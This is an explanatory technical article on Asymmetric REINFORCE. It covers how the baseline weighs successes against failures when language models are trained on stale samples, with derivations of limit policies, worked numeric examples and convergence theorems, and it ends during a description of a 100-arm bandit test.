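# Asymmetric REINFORCE: how the baseline weighs successes against failures in off-policy reinforcement learning

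## Rewards, baselines and stale samples

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) is an algorithm that trains a language model by reinforcement learning on responses written by another model, usually an older copy of the one being trained. It subtracts an adjustable number, the baseline, from each response's reward before using the response to update the model. When a model trains on its own fresh responses, the baseline affects how noisy training is but not its average direction. When the responses come from another model, the baseline also affects how the trained model behaves. Training mostly suppresses failures if the baseline is high and mostly copies successes if it is low. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, introduced the algorithm in June 2025 and was published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning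 conference, that year.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one can treat the model as a policy π, a probability distribution over complete responses y to a prompt. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) set the problem up this way in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, with a single reward r(y) that arrives when the response ends. The reward might be 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. The goal of reinforcement learning is to raise the expected reward V^π = E_π[r(y)], where E_π is the average over responses sampled from π.

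### Imitation and REINFORCE

The simplest way to train a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each supplied response y, training moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇log π(y), which makes y more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts SFT and several reinforcement-learning methods into one formula. The methods differ in where the responses come from and in the coefficient that multiplies ∇log π(y). For SFT that coefficient is always 1, so all responses count equally and none counts negatively.

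For REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, devised for small neural networks, the coefficient is the reward minus a baseline V. The expected update is

E_π[∇log π(y) (r(y) − V)].

The difference r(y) − V is the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0.5, a success gets a weight of +0.5 and a failure a weight of −0.5. If the baseline is lowered to 0.1, the weights become +0.9 and −0.1.

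One might expect such a change to alter what the model learns. It does not, provided the samples come from π itself. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. The proof takes two lines:

E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

so E_π[∇log π(y) (r(y) − V)] = E_π[∇log π(y) r(y)] − V · 0.

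Probabilities sum to one however the parameters move, so a constant that multiplies every response's push cancels out across responses.

The result concerns averages, but a single training run uses only a finite number of samples. Williams gives the example of a unit with two possible outputs, both of which earn a positive reward. With a baseline of zero, the update reinforces whichever output the unit produces, so training behaves like a biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update moves the unit towards the better output. The on-policy baseline therefore matters a good deal in practice, but only because it affects the noise in the updates. Williams also concedes that his theorem gives no basis for preferring one baseline to another.

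Now let the samples come from a different policy μ, the behaviour policy. The first line of the proof becomes

E_μ[∇log π(y)] = Σ μ(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y),

and here the proof stops, because μ(y) in front does not cancel π(y) underneath. What is left depends on how far the two policies have drifted apart. Suppose the parameters are logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. The leftover for each response is then μ(y) − π(y), and the baseline contributes −V times that amount. A positive baseline pushes the current policy away from the behaviour policy, and a negative one pulls it back.

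A prompt with only two possible responses shows the effect. Response A earns a reward of 1 and response B earns 0. The current policy gives each a probability of 0.5, but the older copy that generated the samples produced A with probability 0.2. On fresh samples, the expected gradient for A's logit is 0.25 for every baseline V. On the old samples it is 0.1 + 0.3V, which is 0.4 at a baseline of 1 and 0.1 at a baseline of 0. At a baseline of −1 it is −0.2, so training makes the correct response less likely, because B also has a positive advantage at that baseline and most of the samples are B.

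Off-policy sampling affects more than the baseline term. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that once μ replaces π in the average, the formula no longer gives the gradient of expected reward. In general, no constant V corrects this.

### Where stale samples come from

This matters in practice because language models don't train only on their own fresh responses. Developers prefer fresh responses where they can get them, and *DeepSeekMath* provides evidence for that preference. It compares two versions of a method that fine-tunes a model on correct responses only. One version samples the responses from the initial model, the other from the current model. The two perform about equally early in training, when the models still resemble each other, but later the version with current samples performs clearly better.

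Strict on-policy training is slow. According to Arnal and colleagues, the system must generate a batch of responses, wait for the rewards and update the model before it can generate more. In code generation, web browsing or work with human raters, a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive. The system must also discard each response after one update, because the update changes the policy. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to use each one more than once, or to use responses generated while training another model.

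Asynchronous training reduces the waiting by having some machines keep writing responses while others update the model. By the time a response is used in an update, the model that wrote it is several versions out of date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, call this arrangement increasingly central to large-scale training and test it with samples up to 128 steps old. Methods that compare several responses to the same prompt make the delay worse because, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, they cannot update until the slowest response in the group is complete, and the others grow stale in the meantime. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give two other sources of off-policy data, which are environments too resource-intensive or unstable to query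 again and the deliberate use of expert demonstrations.

Even a brand-new response can be slightly off-policy, because many systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Fakoor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in 16-bit arithmetic on fresh responses generated in 8-bit arithmetic. By iteration 30, the model trained with a standard method scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks. The comparison deserves some caution because they were promoting a competing method, but the mismatch itself is not in doubt.

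Asynchrony does not require stale samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) presents a pipeline that runs generation and training at the same time, with a proof that training stays strictly on-policy. This reduces the time hardware sits idle, but it doesn't help developers who want to train twice on a response that took a lot of compute to generate.

The most common case below is the one Arnal and colleagues study, which they call delayed updates. The current policy trains on samples from the behaviour policy, a frozen copy of itself that is replaced with a new copy every N steps. A larger N means staler data.

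### Importance weights, KL regularisation and GRPO

The standard correction for off-policy samples is to multiply each one by its importance weight, π(y)/μ(y). This gives more influence to responses that the current policy favours and the behaviour policy rarely produced. In the two-response example, A gets a weight of 2.5 and B a weight of 0.625, and the expected push on A returns to 0.25 for every baseline. The baseline's expected contribution is zero again, as in the proof, because μ(y) cancels.

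The ratio for a whole response can have high variance because it is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Yao and colleagues note that it can grow or shrink exponentially with length. If the current policy gave each token of a 1,000-token response 1.01 times the probability the old one did, the response's ratio would be about 21,000. A few such samples can dominate an update, as Huang and colleagues observe when samples get very stale. Practical methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio and cap the ratios. Both changes make the correction inexact, and methods implement them in several ways, including with weights that taper differently for successes and failures.

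KL regularisation limits how far the policy π can move from a reference policy π_ref, which is often the model before reinforcement learning. It subtracts from the objective a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under π_ref.

Older methods computed the baseline by training a second network to predict the reward, and for a language model that network can be as large as the policy. The group mean, which is the average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt, needs less computation. It estimates the behaviour reward V^μ, the expected reward of the behaviour policy, separately for each prompt, so hard problems get a low baseline and easy ones a high baseline. The group mean does not strictly satisfy Williams's condition,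 because a response's own reward enters its baseline. By itself this is harmless on-policy, where it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by the token's importance weight, clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and adds a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to make a token from a good response more likely once it is more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, or to make a token from a bad response less likely once it is less than 1 − ε times as likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the same method in training a large production model, and newer methods are usually compared with GRPO.

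The importance weights had little effect in the original GRPO experiment. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 responses per question and a single update after each round of sampling, so the policy being trained was still the one that had generated the samples. Corrections for stale data are seriously tested only when developers train on samples that are substantially out of date.

### The AsymRE objective

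AsymRE leaves the importance weights out. It takes the REINFORCE update, puts μ in place of π in the average, and accepts that the result is a different algorithm. It performs gradient ascent on

J(π) = E_μ[log π(y) (r(y) − V)].

Arnal and colleagues state that this quantity is not the expected reward, and they do not expect the algorithm to find the best policy in general. But they prove that the algorithm improves on the behaviour policy as long as V stays below the critical value V^μ.

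When rewards are 0 or 1, setting the baseline V to 0 removes failures from the objective, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the successful responses. At V = 1, successes drop out and the model learns only by lowering the probability of failed responses. Values in between use both, so the authors place the algorithm between supervised fine-tuning and off-policy reinforcement learning. For language models, they set each prompt's baseline to the group mean plus a constant δV, called the baseline shift. A negative shift gives successes more weight on every prompt.

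The intuition for preferring a negative shift is that a model learns more from its own mistakes than from another model's, which it might never make itself. By this reasoning, an off-policy learner should give more weight to successes than an on-policy learner does.

The formula also gives a reason to be wary of stale failures. In on-policy training, the pressure against a bad response fades as the response becomes rare, because the model stops sampling it. In off-policy training, the behaviour policy keeps supplying the response at the same rate, however unlikely it has become under the current policy. The objective also has no natural stopping point for failures, because log π(y) falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero. For a stale success, the possible gain is limited because log π(y) cannot rise above zero.

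Neither consideration determines how far to discount failures. In delayed-update training, "another model" is the same model a few hundred steps earlier, and the current policy presumably still makes many of the same errors. On a hard problem, nearly all the samples may be failures, and ignoring them leaves only the rare success to learn from. One could instead keep the failures and weight each by how likely the current policy is to repeat it, or give failures more weight than successes on the argument that they are more valuable. Researchers have defended each of these ways of handling failures in off-policy updates.

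## The case for a low baseline: what the update converges to

Arnal and colleagues defend a low baseline by deriving the limit policy, the policy that AsymRE converges to when the behaviour policy and the baseline are held fixed. The baseline determines which responses the limit policy can still produce, and the update to a single logit mostly explains why.

### The push on one logit

Take a prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and give each response its own logit l(y), so that π(y) = exp(l(y)) / Σ exp(l(z)). Define

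a(y) = μ(y)(r(y) − V) and b = Σ a(y) = V^μ − V.

Here a(y) is a response's advantage multiplied by how often the behaviour policy produces it, and b is the average advantage over all samples. It is also the baseline shift with its sign reversed. Because log π(y) equals l(y) − log Σ exp(l(z)), the AsymRE objective becomes

J = Σ a(y) l(y) − b log Σ exp(l(z)).

Its derivative with respect to l(y), which is the expected update to that logit, is

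a(y) − b π(y).

For the earlier prompt with two responses, this comes to 0.1 + 0.3V for response A, as before.

The term a(y) stays constant throughout training because the samples and the baseline are fixed, while bπ(y) changes with the model. If b is positive, the push on a response weakens as the response becomes more probable. If b is zero, every logit moves at a constant speed indefinitely. If b is negative, each response gets an extra push in proportion to its current probability.

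The shape of the objective also shows why V^μ is the critical value. J is a linear function of the logits minus b times log Σ exp(l(z)), which is convex. So J is concave when V is below V^μ, linear when V equals V^μ, and convex when V is above it. Gradient ascent on a concave function climbs toward the same maximum from any starting point. On a linear function it moves in one direction without end, and on a convex function the direction it climbs depends on where it starts. The plain group mean, the usual baseline in on-policy training, sits at this critical value once the samples are stale.

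At the start of a round, when π still equals μ, the expected update does not depend on the baseline V, as is always true on-policy. The update is μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (V^μ − V)μ(y), which simplifies to μ(y)(r(y) − V^μ). Two runs with very different baselines therefore take the same expected first step, and their updates differ only once the current policy moves away from the behaviour policy.

### The limit policy

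The theorem that Arnal and colleagues prove has three cases. For V below V^μ, the limit policy is

π*(y) = max(a(y) − τ, 0) / b,

where τ is the one number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The starting policy doesn't matter. For V equal to V^μ, only the response with the largest a(y) survives, and if several tie, they keep the proportions they had at the start. For V above V^μ the limit depends on the starting policy. A response y can then be the end point, from some start, if a(y) − a(z) + V − V^μ is positive for every response z.

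If V is lower than every reward, all the a(y) are positive and sum to b, so the threshold τ is zero and the limit policy is a(y)/b. Every response keeps some probability, and the better ones become more likely. Once V exceeds the lowest reward, some of the a(y) are negative. Those responses end at probability zero, and the positive a(y) sum to more than b. The threshold removes the excess by subtracting the same amount from each positive a(y), so any response whose a(y) is smaller than that amount also ends at probability zero.

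Deducting the same amount from every a(y) removes the largest proportion from responses whose a(y) is small. A response can have a small a(y) because its reward is mediocre or because the behaviour policy seldom produced it, however good it is. So a rare and excellent answer can disappear because the samples contain many unrelated failures.

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed this formula well before AsymRE, as a replacement for softmax in classifiers and attention mechanisms. Sparsemax turns a list of scores z into the nearest probability distribution in Euclidean distance, which always has the form max(z − τ, 0). If the scores are a(y)/b, this is the AsymRE limit policy, with τ also divided by b. The paper computes the threshold by sorting the scores from highest to lowest, finding the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th score exceeds the sum of the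 top k scores, then subtracting 1 from that sum and dividing the result by k.

### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has an excellent response with reward 1, a decent one with reward 0.7 and a worthless one with reward 0. The behaviour policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so V^μ is 0.52. The formula gives these limit policies:

| Baseline V | Excellent | Decent | Worthless | Expected reward |
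|---|---|---|---|---|
| (behaviour policy) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.520 |
| −10 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.532 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.601 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.758 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.734 |
| 0.4 to 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |

In the row for V = 0.3, the three values of a(y) are 0.07, 0.24 and −0.09, and b is 0.22. The two positive values sum to 0.31, which is 0.09 more than b, so the threshold lowers each by 0.045. That leaves 0.025 for the excellent response and 0.195 for the decent one, and dividing by b gives probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. The excellent response loses more than half of its a(y), while the decent one loses less than a fifth.

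Expected reward rises with the baseline up to V = 0 and then falls. Arnal and colleagues conclude from their experiments that performance tends to improve as V approaches V^μ from below. It often will, but the theorem doesn't imply this. A higher baseline concentrates the policy more on one response, which helps only if the behaviour policy already favours the best one. If the excellent response had probability 0.6 and the decent one 0.1, V^μ would be 0.67, and the expected reward would rise from 0.97 at V = 0 to 1 at V = 0.28.

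In the table, the decent response is the only one left from V = 0.4, well below V^μ = 0.52. Martins and Astudillo show that softmax puts all the probability on one item only in the limit, as the scores grow without bound, whereas sparsemax does so as soon as the best score leads the second-best by 1. Here, that means the gap between the two largest a(y) is at least b. As V approaches V^μ, b shrinks to zero while the gap generally does not, so with a finite list and no tie for first place, every other response drops out before V reaches V^μ. Arnal and colleagues describe the set of surviving responses as shrinking suddenly at V^μ. Strictly, it is the curvature of the objective that changes there, but their description is fair when many responses have similar a(y), because most of the shrinking then happens in a narrow band just below V^μ.

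In the row for V = 0, the response with the lowest reward, 0, ends with zero probability. This contradicts a minor claim in the paper's main text, that every response keeps some probability when V equals the lowest reward. The proof in the appendix establishes full support only when V is strictly below the lowest reward.

The case for a low baseline is narrower when rewards are 0 and 1, the usual choice for maths problems. For any V from 0 to V^μ, the failures have a(y) of zero or less and the limit policy produces only correct responses, so its expected reward is 1. Within that range, the baseline affects only how many different correct responses survive and how quickly the policy reaches its limit. Arnal and colleagues concede that losing variety may not reduce the expected reward in the tabular setting. They make a plausible but separate argument, which doesn't rest on the theorem, that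 language models have to answer many prompts with one set of parameters, and they expect a loss of variety there to cause overfitting to the training problems and poor test results.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof follows the probabilities instead of the logits. With very small steps, the update changes them at the rate

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) [a(y) − bπ(y) − τ_t],

where τ_t is the average push over all responses, weighted by π. A response gains probability if its push is above average and loses probability if it is below.

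Arnal and colleagues then introduce the function

Φ = Σ a(y)π(y) − (b/2) Σ π(y)²

and show that it changes at a rate equal to the variance of the push a(y) − bπ(y) under the current policy. A variance is never negative, so Φ never falls. It is also bounded, so the variance must die away. Once it has, every response that still has probability is under the same push, τ, and solving a(y) − bπ(y) = τ for π(y) gives (a(y) − τ)/b.

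Completing the square shows that Φ is −b/2 times the squared distance between π and the list of scores a(y)/b, plus a constant. When b is positive, training therefore moves the policy steadily closer to those scores until it reaches the nearest valid distribution, which is their sparsemax. When b is negative, training moves the policy away from the scores, and the policy tends to end up with all its probability on one response.

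For positive b, it remains to show which responses survive. Suppose the probability of a response with a(y) above τ had fallen almost to zero. The brake bπ(y) would also be close to zero, so the push on the response would be close to a(y), which is above the average, and its probability would grow exponentially. It can always recover this way because a softmax never makes a probability exactly zero. Every response with a(y) above τ therefore survives. Only one value of τ gives the required total, because the sum of max(a(y) − τ, 0) falls as τ rises.

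The result also holds for the finite steps used in training if the step size is below 1/(V^μ − V), so a very low baseline needs a small learning rate. In the three-response example, the limit is about 4.5 at V = 0.3 but only 0.095 at V = −10.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a finite list of responses, all of which the behaviour policy can produce, and a separate logit for each. It also assumes exact expected updates instead of estimates from samples, and enough steps to converge. A language model trained for a few hundred steps meets hardly any of these conditions.

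The number of steps matters because some responses vanish much more slowly than others. A response with a(y) below τ loses probability exponentially, at a rate of τ − a(y). If a(y) exactly equals τ, the decay can be as slow as 1/t. In an example from Arnal and colleagues, two equally common responses have rewards of 2 and 0, the baseline is 0, and the probability of the bad response falls roughly as 1/(2t). In the three-response example, a(y) also equals τ for the worthless response at V = 0 and for the excellent response at V = 0.4. A short round at V = 0.4 would therefore leave the model some chance of giving the excellent answer.

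All these rates are proportional to μ(y), which is tiny for any one long response from a language model. If each response had its own logit, training would take almost forever. Language models learn because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones, an effect the tabular model leaves out. Arnal and colleagues say only that they hope the regularities of language models make the theory partly predictive.

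The objective has an upper bound only if V is no higher than the lowest reward. With a higher V, it keeps pushing down the log-probabilities of failures, which also affects the logits. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) warn that this drives the logits towards minus infinity and, without safeguards, eventually makes the model degenerate. This is consistent with the theorem. If V is between the lowest reward and V^μ, the probabilities converge, but the logits of the surviving responses grow without end at rate τ. This is harmless in a tabular policy, where only the differences between logits matter. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so updates that never stop can damage responses they weren't aimed at.

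### Above the critical value

In the three-response example with V set to 0.9, the values of a(y) become 0.01, −0.12 and −0.27, b is −0.38, and the push on each logit is a(y) + 0.38π(y). If the current policy starts at (0.02, 0.08, 0.9), it nearly always gives the worthless response. The pushes are then 0.018 on the excellent response, −0.090 on the decent one and 0.072 on the worthless one. The worthless response has the lowest a(y), but its logit rises fastest because it has 90 per cent of the probability. As its share approaches 1, the push on it grows towards 0.11, and the policy converges to a reward of zero.

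Other starting points lead to other responses. From equal probabilities the policy converges to the excellent response, and from the behaviour policy it converges to the decent one. More outcomes become possible as V rises further above V^μ. Up to V = 0.56 every start leads to the decent response, between 0.56 and 0.775 some starts lead to the excellent one, and above 0.775 the worthless one is possible too. Arnal and colleagues note that the policy follows a case of the replicator equation, which describes how strategies spread in evolutionary game theory. They add that the equation gives no simple rule for predicting the end point from the start. For one three-response problem they plotted the starting points that lead to each response, and the regions do not have straight edges.

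The start at (0.02, 0.08, 0.9) may seem contrived, because under delayed updates each round begins with the current policy equal to the behaviour policy, and from there the example ends at the decent response whether V is 0.52 or 0.9. But on a hard prompt, training can go wrong even when the two policies start equal. Suppose the behaviour policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.001 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.699. Rewards are 0 and 1 and the baseline is 1, so the model learns only from failures. The first updates push hardest against the more common wrong answer. Most of the probability it loses goes to the other wrong answer, which is 300 times as common as the correct one. That gain soon outweighs the penalty on the second wrong answer, and within a few dozen steps of size 1 the model gives that answer almost every time.

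With V = 0, the model converges to the correct answer on the same prompt instead of the wrong one, but much more slowly. It takes more than four thousand steps of the same size before the model is right half the time, because only one sample in a thousand contributes to the update.

The update also changes the logits of responses that don't appear in the samples, for which a(y) is zero and only the term −bπ(y) remains. This term lowers their logits when the baseline is below V^μ and raises them when it is above, with the largest increases going to the likeliest responses, even though none of them has been scored. Any given batch omits almost every response a language model could write, so a baseline above V^μ is probably more dangerous for a language model than for a table with three entries.

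### From imitation to learning from failures only

Several familiar methods correspond to particular values of V. At the low end is plain imitation. For V below every reward, the limit policy can be written as

π*(y) = μ(y) [1 + (r(y) − V^μ)/(V^μ − V)],

which is the behaviour policy with a tilt towards better responses. The tilt shrinks as V falls. The gain in expected reward is the variance of the reward under μ divided by V^μ − V, which in the three-response example is 0.081 at V = −1 and 0.012 at V = −10. Far below all the rewards, the model just copies the behaviour policy, failures included. If the behaviour policy is an expert this may be worth doing, but if it is last week's copy of the same model, training achieves almost nothing. Le Roux and colleagues reach the same conclusion by rewriting the loss, in which the baseline appears as −V times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π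 from μ, which for a negative V is a penalty for leaving μ.

At V = 0, with rewards that are never negative, the limit policy is μ(y)r(y)/V^μ, which is the behaviour policy μ weighted by reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is supervised fine-tuning on the successes. Le Roux and colleagues put STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in this family, since they train a model on the better samples that it or another model has generated. These methods are stable because no sample has a negative weight. They also preserve variety, since a correct answer that was twice as common as another remains twice as common. One drawback, according to Le Roux and colleagues, is that the policy stays close to μ, so the developer has to generate new samples sooner.

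When the baseline V is between 0 and V^μ, failed responses get negative weight, so their probability falls exponentially instead of slowly. But deducting the same amount from every response's weight starts to remove the rarer correct answers. At V = V^μ, the total weight on successes equals the total weight on failures. This setting is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and no importance weights, and it converges to a single response unless there is a tie. At V = 1 only failures affect the update, and above 1 training also pushes down correct answers.

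No value of V guarantees the best policy. Cao and colleagues prove that, without KL regularisation, the update can be zero at an optimal policy only if each sample's weight is proportional to its importance weight, except for samples whose reward equals the baseline. AsymRE gives all samples the same weight. It still meets the condition when rewards are 0 and 1 and V = 0, because failures are exempt and fine-tuning on successes keeps the successes in their original proportions. It can't meet the condition in the three-response example, where V would have to be both 0.7 and 0. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, since it requires the logits, not just the probabilities, to stop changing. This is why the run from equal probabilities at V = 0.9 could still reach the excellent response, though such a starting point can't be relied on when choosing a baseline.

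If the baseline V is the group mean plus a constant shift, the same shift can discourage failures on one prompt and reinforce them on another. For example, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a shift of −0.1, V is 0.4 on a prompt that the behaviour policy solves half the time, so successes get a weight of 0.6 and failures −0.4. On a prompt that it solves 5 per cent of the time, V is −0.05, which is below the reward for failing. Each success then gets a weight of 1.05 and each failure 0.05, so the model learns to imitate failures slightly. Because failures are 19 times as common, they supply almost half of the total weight.

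## When repeated rounds improve the policy

The limit policy describes a single round. Arnal and colleagues prove a second theorem about repeated rounds, in which every round runs to its limit and the baseline V stays the same throughout. It assumes that V is below V^μ for the first behaviour policy, and it has three parts:

1. No round lowers the expected reward.
2. The expected reward converges to some level, and the total probability of responses that earn any other reward shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.
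3. There is a second threshold, V0, and that final level is the highest available reward if and only if V is below V0.

V0 is never higher than V^μ and can be much lower. With a baseline between the two, the policy never gets worse but still ends up at the wrong answer. Arnal and colleagues mention only the guarantee of improvement in their abstract, but the third part matters more for choosing a baseline.

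### Why the reward never falls

The proof is short when V is no higher than the lowest reward, because the limit policy is then μ(y)(r(y) − V)/(V^μ − V). Its expected reward is

Σ μ(y) r(y)(r(y) − V)/(V^μ − V) = (E_μ[r²] − V·V^μ)/(V^μ − V).

Subtracting V^μ leaves E_μ[r²] − (V^μ)² in the numerator, which is the variance of the reward under μ. The gain is therefore Var_μ(r)/(V^μ − V), as given earlier. It is never negative and is zero only if all the responses earn the same reward.

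Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the same result for V = 0 in a different way. He studies imitating whatever led to success, which for a single decision is one round of AsymRE at V = 0. He shows that the gain divided by V^μ equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the two policies, without collecting new samples.

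Russo also shows how small the gain can be. His example is a bandit, a problem in which a policy chooses among options, called arms, that each have their own expected reward. The two arms in his example succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behaviour policy picks them equally often. One round at V = 0 raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 per cent of the possible improvement.

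When V is above the lowest reward, some responses drop out and the simple formula no longer applies. The general proof starts from the responses that survive. With b = V^μ − V and the threshold τ as before, rearranging the limit formula gives r(y) = V + (bπ\*(y) + τ)/μ(y) for each survivor. Multiplying by π\*(y) and adding up gives the expected reward of the limit policy:

V + b Σ π\*(y)²/μ(y) + τ Σ π\*(y)/μ(y).

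Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the first sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first two terms therefore add up to at least V + b, which is V^μ. When V is below V^μ, the threshold τ is never negative, so the last term never lowers the reward. The first sum exceeds 1 by Russo's χ² divergence.

### The first round decides the outcome

A response survives the first round only if μ(y)(r(y) − V) is greater than τ. Since τ is at least zero, every survivor earns more than V. From the second round on, no response has a negative advantage, τ is zero, and nothing else drops out. Each later round multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two responses y and z by

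(r(y) − V)/(r(z) − V).

Each round, the probability of the best survivor grows by a constant factor relative to that of every lower-reward survivor, so convergence is exponential. The first round alone determines whether the best survivor is also the best response overall. Raising V can remove responses from the set of survivors but never add any, and every response survives when V is below all the rewards. There is therefore a single cut-off, V0, above which the best response does not survive.

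In the three-response example, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and behaviour probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the worthless response contributes −0.3V for V between 0 and V0, so the threshold subtracts 0.15V from the contribution of each of the other two. The excellent response contributes 0.1(1 − V), which is more than 0.15V as long as V is below 0.4. V0 is therefore 0.4, while V^μ is 0.52.

At V = 0.45, the first round raises the expected reward from 0.52 to 0.70, where it stays in every later round. A developer who watched only the reward would see a quick improvement and then a plateau, and could not tell that the policy had lost a better response.

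V0 also depends heavily on how often the behaviour policy produces the best response. If the excellent response had probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, with the difference going to the decent one, V^μ would fall only slightly, to 0.49, but V0 would fall to about 0.06. This limits the theorem's practical value. A developer can estimate V^μ by averaging rewards, but calculating V0 requires the reward and frequency of the best response, which may not appear in the samples. In general, V0 is guaranteed only to be no lower than the lowest reward.

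The two thresholds coincide when rewards are 0 and 1 and each response always earns the same reward. In that case, every baseline below V^μ eliminates the failures, either in one round or gradually. The gap between V0 and V^μ matters when rewards are graded, as in the example, or depend partly on chance, as with Russo's arms.

### Speed against safety

A very low baseline removes the risk of losing the best response but slows training. The table shows how long the three-response example takes to give the excellent response a probability of 99 per cent.

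| Baseline V | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| −10 | 231 |
| −1 | 40 |
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.399 | 17 |
| 0.45 | never |

At V = −10, the advantages of the excellent and decent responses are 11 and 10.7, so each round increases the odds of the excellent one over the decent one by less than 3 per cent. At V = 0 the increase is 43 per cent, and at V = 0.3 it is 75 per cent after the first round. But a higher baseline takes more probability from the excellent response in the first round. The run at V = 0.3 is behind the run at V = 0 for four rounds and overtakes it in the fifth. At V = 0.399, the first round cuts the excellent response's probability to 0.002, and the faster growth afterwards doesn't fully make up for the loss.

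Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give explicit bounds for V = 0. They prove that repeated rounds converge to the best response that the first policy could produce. Let D be the initial probability of the best response and E the ratio of the best reward to the second-best. Coming within ε of the best reward then takes at most

log((1 − D)/(Dε))/log E

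rounds. In the three-response example, 99 per cent on the excellent response corresponds to ε = 0.003. The bound is 23 rounds, reasonably close to the actual 18.

The bound grows without limit as the two best rewards approach each other. Brun and Sun therefore add a second bound, log(1/D)/ε, which doesn't depend on the second-best reward. Progress is slow with Russo's two arms, for example, where the better arm takes 230 rounds at V = 0 to reach a probability of 99 per cent.

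Raising the baseline to V = 0.49 helps a great deal here. The expected advantages of the two arms become 0.005 and 0.015, so the better arm's odds triple every round and its probability reaches 99 per cent in five rounds. The policy does not risk losing this arm, because 0.49 is still below the expected reward of both arms. A baseline can therefore be very close to V^μ and still be safe if the arms' expected rewards are close together.

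These counts assume that each round runs to its limit, and rounds take longer to converge when V is near V^μ. For Russo's arms, b falls from 0.5 at V = 0 to 0.01 at V = 0.49, so at the same learning rate a round needs roughly 50 times as many steps. The higher baseline therefore saves few gradient steps and mainly reduces how often the developer must refresh the behaviour policy. Fewer refreshes are still useful when each one interrupts training or when the developer can reuse samples within a round.

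Because of this trade-off, Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering the baseline V as the number of steps in a round increases. More steps bring the policy closer to the limit policy and make the responses that the limit excludes rarer. This is a sound precaution, but the theorem gives no formula for how much to lower V as rounds get longer.

The theorem also keeps V fixed, whereas the language-model version of AsymRE sets V to the group mean plus a constant shift, so V rises as the policy improves. The first part of the theorem still holds for any negative shift, because it applies to each round separately. The other two parts don't carry over directly, because a response can now lose all its probability in any round, not just the first. In the three-response example, setting V to the exact V^μ of each round plus a shift of −0.2 starts V at 0.32. By the fifth round, V has risen above 0.7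 and the decent response has a negative advantage. The excellent response has all the probability after five rounds, whereas with V fixed at 0.3 it takes 13 rounds to reach 99 per cent. But a shift of −0.1 starts V at 0.42, which eliminates the excellent response in the first round.

### At the critical value and above it

In the exact setting of the theorem, the expected reward can't fall when V = V^μ. Arnal and colleagues are too pessimistic about this case when they remark that once V reaches V^μ, the guarantee of improvement no longer holds and the expected reward can fall. The surviving response is the one with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V^μ). These quantities sum to zero over all responses, so the largest can't be negative, and that response earns at least V^μ. If several responses tie, the same argument applies to each.

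The reward can fall only if V is above V^μ, and a small excess may do no harm. In the three-response example, the reward still rises to 0.70 for V up to 0.56. A large excess can do harm even when the two policies are equal at the start of the round, as on the earlier hard prompt, where training at V = 1 eliminated the correct answer.

The policy loses variety when V = V^μ. Unless there is a tie, only one response survives, so later rounds have nothing to compare it with and the policy can't improve further.

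### A bandit with a hundred arms

Arnal and colleagues test the theorem on a bandit with 100 arms, whose expected rewards they draw at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy is a softmax over logits that rise from 0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, regardless of the arms' rewards. It chooses its most likely arm about 10 per cent of the time and its least likely arm about 20,000 times less often. In the run they report, V^μ is about 0.54 and the best arm has an expected reward of 0.999. They initialise the current policy to the behaviour policy and apply exact expected updates with a learning rate of 1.

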